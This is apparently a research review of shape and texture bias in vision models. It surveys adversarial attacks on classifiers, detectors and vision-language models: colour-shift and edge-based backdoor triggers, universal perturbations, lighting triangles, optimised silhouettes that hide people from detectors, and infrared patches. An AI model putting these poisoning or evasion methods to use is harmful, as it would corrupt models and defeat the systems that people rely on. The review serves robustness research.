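The ordinary ResNet-50 lost far more performance from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and not on texture. A modern training recipe, with longer training and more varied image alterations, more than doubled the performance that the same architecture kept. CLIP's transformer, which classified images here without a language model attached, came closest to people in every column.

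The pattern also depends on what the network learned to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five sets of medical images and five sets of aerial and satellite images. Most of the medical models lost a lot of accuracy without colour, which matters for recognising stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was the model trained on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. The remote-sensing models lost much more accuracy from smoothing than the models trained on everyday photographs, and were less sensitive to shuffling. This makes sense because farmland and residential areas look like textures from above. We would learn little about either kind of model from a shape-bias score measured on cats and bottles.

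However, the comparison between shape and texture is weakened because the two treatments are not equally severe. In checks that Burgert and colleagues ran on their own method, smoothing left about 52% of the measured texture, while a 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the measured shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. When they drew only the seams of an 8 × 8 shuffle over an intact photograph, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 7% after the full shuffle. The seams alone therefore reduce accuracy substantially, but they don't explain the whole loss.

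Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two treatments on one scale. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features that record patterns of brightness and colour at several scales. From the unaltered images they learn the directions in that feature space that best separate the 16 categories. They then measure separability as

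J = (spread between the category averages) / (spread of images within each category)

and define the damage that a treatment does, which they call the Semantic Degradation Index, as

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If blurring the images reduced J from 4 to 3, the blur's SDI would be 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. A warp that also reduced J to 3 would count as equally damaging, so any difference between a model's accuracy on the blurred images and on the warped ones would reflect the model and not the treatment.

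At similar SDI values, all five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. This suggests the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded. The vision transformers generally lost less accuracy than the CNNs under both blur and warping.

Matching the damage is a clear improvement, but it doesn't end the dispute. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth warp, which bends contours without cutting them, so a network that depends on local shape might cope with it well. Blur removes fine contours as well as texture, and in their own checks it cut one of the two shape measures to 57% of its original value. The scale also depends on the choice of hand-designed features, although three alternative measures of separability gave broadly similar trends. Part of the disagreement is probably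 about words, because a patch of fur a few dozen pixels wide with an edge running through it is both texture and local shape.

### Measuring each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues instead built a test of sensitivity called REFINED-BIAS. Ten of its 20 classes are easy to recognise by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each class has 300 images, and each image carries one cue. For shape, the researchers cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they rearranged patches from inside the object, away from its boundary.

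They recruited 88 people, of whom 66 labelled the new images and 22 the old cue-conflict images. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on the new images, compared with 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture on the cue-conflict images. The comparison slightly favours the new test, because participants had to identify two classes in each cue-conflict image but only one in each new image. The participants were also people from the researchers' lab and their acquaintances. Still, the low agreement on texture makes the cue-conflict images a poor basis for claims about texture.

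The score uses the rank of the correct label among all the labels the model knows, instead of counting only first choices:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of shape images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image i. An image scores 1 if the correct label ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on the texture images.

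Reporting the shape and texture percentages separately avoids the flaw in the old ratio, which can be the same for models that recognise shapes at very different rates. A model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. So does a model that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%, although it names the shape ten times as often.

The ratio can also be misleading for real models. The table shows four of the 32 ResNet-50s that Kim and colleagues compared, which share an architecture but were trained differently.

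| Training | Old shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Mixed augmentation (blended and partly covered images) | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary photographs plus photographs repainted in other styles | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training, largest perturbations | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias and the lowest sensitivity to shape. The network with mixed augmentation recognises shapes best, but it scores slightly lower than the ordinary one on the old test. Across all 12 adversarially trained networks, the balance between shape and texture did not change significantly on the new measure, while shape preference on the old test rose more than it did with any of the methods designed to teach shape.

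The old measure of shape bias is similarly misleading for compressed networks. When Kim and colleagues stored the parameters of ResNets with less and less numerical precision, the old measure of shape bias rose while ImageNet accuracy fell. The new measure showed that the networks steadily lost sensitivity to both shape and texture.

Among CNNs, sensitivity to shape rises with the size of the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a single unit. BagNet-9, whose receptive fields are at most 9 pixels across, scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to both. Swin and CMT, transformers that combine local and global information, were more sensitive to shape than a plain vision transformer. Three open versions of CLIP's image encoder all leaned significantly towards shape on the new test, but only one did on the old test.

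REFINED-BIAS has limits. None of its images has conflicting shape and texture cues, so the test can't show which cue a model would follow if both were present, although Kim and colleagues compute a preference from the model's sensitivity to each. The shape and texture images come from different classes, so the balance between the two cues depends on which classes the researchers chose. When they used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the effects of shape-focused training were no longer significant. They also judged the benchmark partly by whether it matched their expectations, including that adversarial training should favour neither cue. That expectation is a reasonable guess, but because it is a guess, a match with it is weaker evidence that the benchmark is valid.

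A contour drawing can also be recognisable from its details alone. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) had already examined whether networks that cope with changes of style use the arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests this directly with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it recognises both, so the content of the tiles alone can't give the answer.

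The study tested 86 image models. An ordinary ResNet-50 solved 17% of the anagram pairs. A vision transformer trained on labels solved 24%, and a SigLIP transformer of the same size, trained on images and text, solved 78%, although the two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training considerably raised shape bias on the standard test but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Together with the table above, this suggests that training on repainted pictures improves a network's use of contours but not its ability to recognize how the parts of an object fit together.

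### Which claims survive

ImageNet-trained CNNs do usually follow texture in the original cue-conflict images, but whether they depend on texture in ordinary photographs is disputed. Burgert and colleagues found that they rely more on local shape, while Jiang and colleagues found that they rely more on texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 does use shape, but it copes much worse than people do with disrupted parts.

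Two claims hold up well across the newer measures. Training can greatly change a network's use of shape without changing its architecture. Encoders trained on images and text also use shape better than ordinary CNNs, whether the test removes cues, isolates them or rearranges tiles. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, also did very well on the anagrams, so language is not necessary for this. Most of the evidence concerns encoders and classifiers. For complete VLMs, the shape bias of around 60% measures preference, and the matching tests by Eppel and colleagues are better evidence of how well they recognise shapes.

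Adversarial training makes networks prefer shape in the old test largely by making them worse at following texture, so the claim that it teaches them to recognise shapes is not correct in its usual form. Adversarially trained models are harder to fool by design and also have high shape bias scores. Including them in a study can therefore produce a correlation between the old score and robustness, even if recognising shapes contributes nothing to robustness.

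Correlations with the old shape-bias score can even reverse depending on which models are compared. Kim and colleagues found that models preferring texture were more accurate on ImageNet among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, while models preferring shape were more accurate among different architectures trained similarly. The choice of measure also matters. Across the 86 models in the anagram study, resistance to random noise correlated at 0.81 with the anagram score and at 0.62 with the old score. A study that links shape to robustness therefore needs to report sensitivity to each cue and check whether the link remains without the adversarially trained models.

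## How do attackers change an image while people still see the same object?

An attacker can make a large change that people discount, instead of keeping every pixel change tiny. People's shape bias of 96% suggests that colour, lighting and surface are good candidates for such changes, as long as the outline stays the same.

As with the elephant-skinned cat, though, people may name the object correctly and still notice the alteration. Attack designers have often assumed that people won't notice.

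### Shifting every colour at once

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on human shape bias. They cited research on early word learning, which found that people naming a new object give more weight to its shape than to its size or texture, and they applied the finding to colour. In their formulation, the attacker looks for an image x* such that

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

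The altered image must look like the same object to a person but get a different label from the classifier. Nobody can calculate what a person will see, so the attack needs a rule to stand in for human vision. Hosseini and Poovendran's rule is to keep the brightness of every pixel unchanged.

One attack describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers, which serves as brightness). It adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts per image, starting with tiny changes in saturation, and stops when the model's answer changes.

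Shifting the hue a third of the way round the color wheel turns a red pixel of (200, 40, 40) into a green one of (40, 200, 40). Two of the three color channels change by 160, which is 20 times the common limit of 8. The shift preserves brightness only roughly. Both pixels have an HSV value of 200, but the green looks lighter to people, so the contrast along an edge can change.

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked image classifiers by shifting the colours of photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. The attack cut VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and a single random hue shift was enough to fool the network on more than 14% of images. A network adversarially trained against small perturbations did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training VGG16 on colour-shifted images raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expect that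 it would still fail on other large changes.

These results are compatible with Burgert and colleagues' finding that an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 92% of its accuracy without colour. A greyscale image only removes a cue, while this attack supplies a misleading one and can try many colours until one works. *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018), which starts from the same intuition about shape, points out that the attack can produce only a limited variety of images because it gives every pixel the same shift and works only on colour images.

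### Do people notice?

Hosseini and Poovendran showed sample images but did not test them on viewers. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested images from this attack and five later ones on viewers. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The images appeared one at a time, and a participant might never see the original of an altered image. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

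| Attack | Altered images that fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift (2018) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv, which recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF, which recolours regions in colours typical of them | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack, which uses an image generator | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP, which uses an image generator | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
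| ACA, which uses an image generator | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

People noticed all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if the two average ratings were within 0.2 of each other, and the smallest gap was 1.1. The hue shift got a higher rating than four of the five newer attacks but rarely fooled the classifier. Their test used larger photographs than those in CIFAR-10, a different network and only images that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. Any of these differences could explain why the hue shift did so much worse than in 2018.

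The participants knew that some images had been altered and had practised spotting alterations, so people who aren't looking for them would probably notice fewer. The study measured whether participants noticed the changes, but didn't test whether they still saw the same object. It is plausible that people would name the same object after a hue shift, but doubtful after ACA, which often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

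Automatic measures also poorly predict what people notice. A combined ranking from eight measures of image quality put NCF first, although people found its images the least convincing. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 formulas that compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ agreed best with people's ratings, but its correlation with them was rarely above 0.3. GPT-4o, given similar instructions, rated 89% of the hue-shifted images as modified, but only 29% of AdvPP's.

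### A colour shift as a trigger

Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor*, a paper from the 2023 CVPR conference, cite the same human shape bias and use a colour shift as a backdoor trigger. The attacker adds the same three numbers, t, to the three colour values of every pixel p:

p′ = p + t

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack searches for a new color shift for each image. In the backdoor attack, one shift works on every image, and the attacker only has to add poisoned images to a dataset, without controlling the training.

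Larger shifts are easier for a model to learn but look less natural. To find a compromise, Jiang, Li and colleagues briefly trained a stand-in model on each candidate shift and measured how well it learned the trigger, penalising candidates that changed the images too much.

With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) in tests on four image classifiers was between 96.3% and 99.7%. Clean accuracy changed little, with the largest drop on ImageNet, from 71.7% to 69.1%. Searching for a shift was useful but not essential, because a randomly chosen shift had an ASR of 83.5% to 92.0%.

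The colour shift remains effective after common methods of cleaning an incoming image. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression cut the attack success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 41.6%, but that of the colour shift only from 97.6% to 96.9%. The most effective of the three treatments, which also retrained the model briefly, reduced the colour shift's rate to 87.6%.

Tools that look for backdoors also missed it. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would make the model put any image in one particular class, but a colour cast changes the whole image. STRIP blends other pictures into the input and flags the model if the answer stays the same. Blending disturbs the colour cast, so the answer changes as it would for a clean image.

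Varying hue and saturation by up to 30% during training only lowered the ASR from 97.6% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10. Similar training protected much better against Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, probably because it teaches a model not to rely on colour to identify objects. In poisoned data, however, one colour cast does predict the attacker's label.

The evidence that people won't notice the color shift is much weaker. Jiang, Li and colleagues limit the shift with three similarity formulas. PSNR is based on the average squared change to the pixels, SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares features extracted by a trained network. They argue that a person who has never seen the original could not notice the shift, but they report no test with viewers. Fazlija and colleagues' participants noticed hue shifts without seeing the originals. The *Color Backdoor* shift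 is more restricted and may be harder to spot, but the similarity scores aren't enough to establish that.

### A trigger in the image's own edges

*Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides the trigger in an image's contours instead of changing its surfaces. An edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph, and the attacker gives the tracing a single colour, such as a muted green. A neural network then blends the tracing into the photograph so faintly that the result looks unchanged. During training, a second network has to recover the tracing after random crops, flips and rotations, so the first learns to hide it in a form that survives them.

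A slight change is harder to see at an edge, where the image already changes sharply, than in a clear sky, so attackers can hide a signal in the edges. An outline also remains an outline when the picture is flipped or resized. Zhang and colleagues argue that a signal in the edges won't interfere with a CNN's ordinary task if the CNN has a texture bias, meaning that it decides mostly by texture. Burgert and colleagues later found that CNNs rely heavily on local shape, which casts doubt on that argument.

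The trigger differs from image to image because every photograph has different edges. Only the colour stays the same, so a defence that searches for one fixed pattern cannot find it. The researchers also planted ten triggers in one model, each with its own colour and target label.

With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.5% on a VGG-19 classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 80.8% for an unpoisoned model. The attack depended on the edges. When a similar network hid the same picture in every CIFAR-10 image, the ASR was only 13.4%.

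*Poison Ink* has two weaknesses. Its faint trigger needs many poisoned examples. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was only 10.5%, about chance level for ten classes, but at 3% it was 94.2%. Its resistance to image processing depends partly on how the victim trains the model. When training did not include random transformations, shrinking and padding the test images cut the ASR from 99.9% to 39.8%.

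Blurring CIFAR-10 images to weaken their edges lowered the attack success rate to 40.6%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 52.5%. A form of adversarial training adapted to backdoors raised the attack success rate by about 6.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training may have pushed the model to learn edges better.

*Poison Ink* also tested whether people could spot its poisoned images. Thirty volunteers, all familiar with backdoor attacks, saw a clean photograph beside its poisoned version and chose the one they thought was clean. They wrongly chose the *Poison Ink* version 53.3% of the time for ImageNet photographs and 46.7% for CIFAR-10, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They never made this mistake with four cruder triggers, including a patch.

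The study reports 1,500 answers for each method, but every error rate is a multiple of 1/60. This would be very unlikely with 1,500 answers, which suggests that the rates come from far fewer. If there were only 60 answers, the true error rate on ImageNet could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 66%.

Even so, *Poison Ink* did well in a side-by-side comparison, which is a demanding test. It did so with a small change, since its PSNR of 41.6 corresponds to a typical change of about 2 steps out of 255 per pixel value. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether people overlook large changes to colour or light.

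### Attacks on vision-language models

Two attacks from 2026 apply these approaches to VLMs. In the AAAI paper *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, Fang, Fang and Wang add the same perturbation to every image and keep each pixel change small. They call the perturbation texture-constrained because it repeats a small square of pattern across the picture; it doesn't imitate the surface of any object. The attack also alters the vectors that represent the user's words. It aims to make the model give a fixed answer, such as "I am sorry", whatever the image or question.

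Fang and colleagues score success by how close in meaning the model's answer is to the target, with a maximum of 1. On photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, the attack raised the average scores for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2 from 0.36–0.46 to 0.85–0.90. Attacks built on LLaVA also transferred to commercial models, with attack success rates of 37.9% on GPT-4o, 41.3% on Gemini 2.0 and 49.6% on Claude 3.5. Two older methods reached at most 8.5% on these models.

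It is unclear how much the texture contributes. In one test on LLaVA, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.69 without the changes to the text. Fang and colleagues also compared two earlier universal perturbations, only one of which had a texture constraint. The one without it scored higher on all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

They call their perturbation imperceptible because of its size limit, which they give as 8 steps out of 255 in one place and 16 in another. They report no test with viewers. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers often spotted a checkerboard-like trigger with a typical change of only about 3 steps. The volunteers mistook the altered image for the clean one 38% of the time on ImageNet and 17% on CIFAR-10. A regular pattern can therefore be visible even when every change is small.

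The other attack, from *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), leaves the objects as they are and adds one half-transparent triangle of coloured light, which covers at most about 5% of a square picture. Nine numbers set the triangle's position, size, colour and corners. For each picture, a search procedure tries many triangles, then keeps and recombines the most effective ones, looking for one that makes the correct label improbable.

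The attack reduced the accuracy of four versions of CLIP from 93–98% to 11–36% on 300 COCO photographs with 80 possible labels. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did worst, dropping from 93% to 11%. An earlier attack that imitates natural spots of light lowered the same models' accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the altered pictures to VLMs built on two of these encoders, with GPT-4 grading the answers. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about the pictures fell from 68% to 24%, and InstructBLIP's fell from 68% to 15%. Captioning declined less, with LLaVA-1.5's score for consistency with the picture falling from 78.6 to 56.2.

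The attack also worked on real objects, though less consistently. The researchers projected triangles onto them with a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out, and VLMs mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. OpenAI's encoder, the most vulnerable on the digital images, was among the more resistant in this test.

Zhao and colleagues consider the attack stealthy because lighting varies naturally, but they report no test with viewers. People would probably still recognise the objects, but many would notice the sharp-edged coloured triangle because it is not an ordinary lighting effect.

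The models' mistakes suggest that they may have recognised the triangle of light as an object in its own right, and not only as a disturbance to another object's surface. Under attack, models described a tyre as a pink umbrella and a swan as a kite, and one version of CLIP labelled a bed "kite". Umbrellas and kites both resemble a coloured triangle. The experiment can't confirm this interpretation because it didn't compare triangles with other shapes of light of the same colour and size.

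## Can an outline alone fool a model?

An outline alone can fool image classifiers and object detectors. A plain silhouette can make a classifier name almost any class it knows, and a plain white shape placed over a person can stop a detector from finding that person. The evidence on VLMs is less clear. Several attacks on them use optimised geometry, but most also change texture or brightness, and their controls suggest that geometry only partly explains why they work.

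Unlike colour and lighting attacks, geometric attacks change an object's contours and leave its surface alone. Small details of a contour could matter a great deal even to classifiers known for texture bias, since Burgert and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies heavily on local shape.

### Turning a contour into numbers

An attacker who optimises pixels can calculate how each pixel affects the model's error. An outline is harder to optimise because it is a curve rather than a grid of values. In *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025) describe the curve with a short list of numbers and draw it in a way that lets them calculate how each number affects the model's error.

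They treat the contour as the path of a moving point. Its position at time t is

F(t) = Σₖ cₖ e^(ikt), with k from −K to K and t from 0 to 2π

The real part of F(t) is the point's horizontal position, and the imaginary part is its vertical position. Each term acts like an arrow of fixed length |cₖ| that makes |k| full turns as t runs from 0 to 2π, in the opposite direction if k is negative. Joining the arrows end to end gives the point's position.

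The term c₀ doesn't rotate, so it only sets the centre of the shape. If only c₁ is non-zero, a single arrow turns once and its tip draws a circle of radius |c₁|. Adding c₋₁, which turns at the same speed in the opposite direction, stretches the circle into an ellipse. Further terms add bulges and dents. With c₁ = 1 and c₋₂ = 0.2, the distance from the centre is |1 + 0.2e^(−3it)|, which rises to 1.2 and falls to 0.8 three times per circuit, so the contour is a rounded triangle. Terms with larger |k| turn faster and add finer detail. A shape with K = 25 has 51 complex coefficients, or 102 real numbers, whereas a 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels.

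The next step is to decide which pixels lie inside the contour. The winding number of a pixel is the number of times the contour goes round it. Someone standing on the pixel and turning to face the moving point would make one full turn if the pixel were inside a simple contour. Outside it, the turns in each direction would cancel out. Wang and colleagues approximate this number from N points along the contour:

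W(x₀, y₀) ≈ (1/N) Σⱼ [(xⱼ − x₀)yⱼ′ − (yⱼ − y₀)xⱼ′] / [(xⱼ − x₀)² + (yⱼ − y₀)²]

Here (x₀, y₀) is the pixel, (xⱼ, yⱼ) is the j-th point on the contour, and xⱼ′ and yⱼ′ are the rates at which x and y change along the contour at that point. For a pixel at the centre of a circle of radius r, the top and bottom of every fraction both equal r², so W is 1. The absolute value of W, limited to the range 0 to 1, sets the pixel's brightness, which gives a white shape on a black background.

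The exact winding number jumps from 0 to 1 at the contour, and a jump gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The approximate sum changes more gradually near the contour, so a slight change to a coefficient slightly changes the brightness of nearby pixels. The effect of each coefficient on the model's error L then follows from the chain rule:

∂L/∂cₖ = Σₚ (∂L/∂Iₚ) · (∂Iₚ/∂cₖ)

Iₚ is the brightness of pixel p. The first factor measures how the error changes with that brightness, and the second measures how the brightness changes with the coefficient. The optimiser uses the result to adjust all the coefficients slightly, then repeats the process. Without restrictions, it can produce spiky, unrealistic shapes, so a penalty keeps c₁ and c₋₁ larger than the coefficients that add detail.

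### Silhouettes and hidden people

Wang and colleagues first tested whether a silhouette could replace a photograph. For each class, they adjusted the coefficients to maximize the probability that a classifier gave that class. They did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on seven classifiers, five CNNs and two transformers. Success rose with the number of terms, K. Once K exceeded 20, most of the classifiers gave the intended label to more than 96% of the silhouettes, while the Swin transformer did so for about 90%. In one example, the probability of "ice bear" rose from 1% at K = 5 to 99% at K = 25.

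Some of these silhouettes are recognizable to people. The one for "tench" looks like a fish. The one that ResNet-50 labelled "golden retriever" with 82% confidence is more abstract, although Wang and colleagues see ears and paws in its outline. They did not ask viewers to name the shapes.

A success rate above 90% also doesn't mean that models recognise ordinary silhouettes that well. The VLMs that Baranwal and colleagues tested recognised many objects in colour but not in silhouette. An optimiser with 102 numbers to adjust can find the contour details a classifier associates with a class, including ones a person wouldn't draw.

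The attack on detectors uses the same method. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score, and users typically ignore boxes that score below about 50%. Wang and colleagues placed a white shape over a person, scaled to about 60% of the height and width of the person's box, and optimised its outline to lower the confidence of the YOLOv3 detector.

YOLOv3's confidence fell to 15.9% when the optimised shape covered part of the person, but stayed between 93.2% and 94.9% with a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle or a star of similar area. Simply covering part of the person was therefore not enough to fool the model. On 140 COCO photographs, the attack again succeeded more often as the number of terms increased. It also worked on the detectors RetinaNet and FCOS.

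Wang and colleagues expect an attack based on shape to withstand changes in lighting better than one based on colour, but they tested it only in digital images and did not test a VLM.

### Curved lines in infrared images

Infrared cameras record heat, so a shirt's printed pattern mostly disappears while the person's warm outline remains. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* that contours and thermal contrast therefore carry more of the meaning in an infrared image than in an ordinary photograph. They designed a patch of curved lines to attack VLMs adapted to infrared images.

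The patch starts as a 5 × 5 grid of cells. One set of numbers switches cells on or off, and another bends the lines between them. The lines are black by default. The same patch has to work on every image, unlike an attack that builds a new pattern for each one.

The search doesn't target a particular wrong answer. Hu, Dong and colleagues first collect the encoder's vectors for clean images of people and calculate their average, μ, and the main directions in which they vary, U. If z′ is the vector of an image with the patch, the search tries to increase

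r = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(z′ − μ)‖²

Multiplying by I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, removes any movement along the usual directions, such as changes in a person's pose or distance. The remainder measures how far the patch has moved the image away from the encoder's normal range for people. A second term in the objective rewards patches that change which images the encoder represents as similar. The attacker needs access to the encoder's vectors but not its parameters.

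The main test used 300 infrared images of people, which other researchers had synthesised from COCO photographs. An attack succeeded if a CLIP encoder chose any of the other 79 object categories over "person". The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for the full patch, versions with one component changed, and the strongest of three earlier infrared patches adapted to the same task.

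| | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full curved-grid patch | 94.3 | 61.7 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| Same patch, simpler search method | 76.0 | 54.7 | 30.3 | 46.3 |
| Pixels optimised one by one | 30.3 | 21.7 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Straight lines instead of curves | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Random arrangement of lines | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Strongest earlier patch | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.7 | 27.7 |

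The patch also affected complete VLMs. LLaVA-1.5's caption score, which measures how well captions match the image, fell from 66.0 to 48.8, and its question-answering accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.3%. Across six VLMs, caption scores fell by 15 to 20 points and question-answering accuracy by 16 to 23 points. The most effective of the earlier patches lowered LLaVA-1.5's question-answering accuracy to 57.3%.

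The patch built on OpenAI's encoder transferred unevenly to other encoders, fooling Meta-CLIP on 51% of images but OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP on only about 14%. It transferred much better between datasets. Although it was built on the synthetic images, it fooled OpenAI's encoder on 93% to 100% of images from four collections recorded with real thermal cameras.

The attack also worked in physical tests, in which the researchers attached cold patches under a person's outer clothing and filmed the person with an infrared camera from about 6 to 13 metres away. The average ASR was 70.8% indoors and 74.0% outdoors. Adversarial training on the patch lowered the ASR in the digital test from 94.3% to 15.3%, but a new patch optimised against the retrained model raised it to 78.0%.

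### One shape for two cameras

Some systems combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one, so a pattern visible to only one of the cameras may not fool them. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same shape for both cameras. Their patch is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales, made of curved-edged triangles nested at three sizes.

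Both versions of the patch have the same outline and are filled with a twisted pattern based on the Fraser spiral, an optical illusion in which circles appear to form a spiral. The pattern is coloured in the ordinary image and grey in the infrared one. Because the patch has this pattern as well as an outline, the attack doesn't isolate shape the way Wang and colleagues' white silhouettes do.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the patch on 300 COCO photographs and synthetic infrared versions of them. They counted an attack as successful only if the encoder classified both images of a pair correctly without the patch and misclassified both with it. The attack success rate was 67.8% for OpenAI CLIP, 77.2% for OpenCLIP, 68.3% for Meta-CLIP and 73.9% for EVA-CLIP. The better of two earlier patches designed for both visible-light and infrared cameras reached 25% to 36%.

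The curved edges and the spiral filling both raised the ASR. It fell to between 57.2% and 67.1% with straight edges instead of curves, and to between 50.5% and 64.4% with curves but no spiral filling. The filling contributed somewhat more than the curvature on all four encoders.

They then gave the same altered images to six VLMs without optimising them again. LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 78.5 to 65.4 on the ordinary images and from 65.4 to 50.3 on the infrared ones. These VLMs had the same types of encoder as the classifiers, so the result shows that the attack transfers between tasks, but not that it transfers to an unfamiliar encoder. The study was entirely digital.

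### Bending the image and drawing an X

Instead of adding a shape, an attacker can distort the ones already in the picture. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, imitate the wrinkles of cloth or paper. They define a height z for every point in the image by adding waves of large, medium and small size. Each pixel then takes its colour from a nearby position:

û = u + γᵤ · ∂z/∂u, and likewise for the vertical coordinate v

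Here u is the pixel's horizontal coordinate and γᵤ sets the strength of the distortion. The distortion leaves pixels unchanged where the imagined surface is flat, since the slope there is zero, and shifts them where it is steep, so straight edges bend. The attack also adjusts brightness to suggest the shading of the folds. A genetic algorithm tests many combinations of wrinkle settings on each image, keeps the most effective and recombines them.

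*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only two thin diagonal lines forming an X. The lines contain 1,532 pixels, about 1% of the picture. The attacker optimises the colour of each pixel along them, so the X restricts where the attack can act and is not a plain shape.

The two studies report the same accuracy on unaltered COCO images. The table gives the accuracy of four CLIP encoders, in percent, after each attack. "Random wrinkles" is a variant that seems to draw the wrinkle settings at random instead of evolving them.

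| | No attack | Random wrinkles | Evolved wrinkles | X-shaped lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 93 | 53 | 42 | 41 |
| OpenCLIP | 97 | 52 | 43 | 30 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98 | 68 | 58 | 61 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98 | 75 | 66 | 64 |

Both attacks carried over to VLMs. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions fell from 68% to 45% with wrinkles and to 47% with the X. Its caption score fell from 78.6 to 54.5 with wrinkles and to 46.4 with the X. The older OpenFlamingo's accuracy on questions fell further, from 45% to 14% under both attacks.

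The caption scores are less reliable than they look because another AI model assigned them. Hu, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini score the same 60 captions. The two models agreed poorly, and GPT-4's scores averaged 3.3 points higher on a 30-point scale. But the models agreed 93% of the time on whether answers to questions were correct.

The title of the X study calls its perturbations imperceptible, but each pixel on the lines can change by about 64 steps out of 255, eight times the common limit of 8. The appendix more carefully describes the attack as sparse and states that its success is not evidence that people can't see the changes. Neither study tested this with human viewers.

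### Is it occlusion?

A shape placed over an object also hides part of it. Wang and colleagues' comparison with ordinary shapes shows that the amount of area covered can't explain their result, but it doesn't control for which parts are covered. Another of their experiments suggests that this matters. They used the same method to find the smallest region that would change ResNet-50's answer if hidden, and covering a boxer dog's face, about 11% of the image, changed the answer to "basenji". An optimised outline may also cover a part of a person that a centred ellipse leaves visible.

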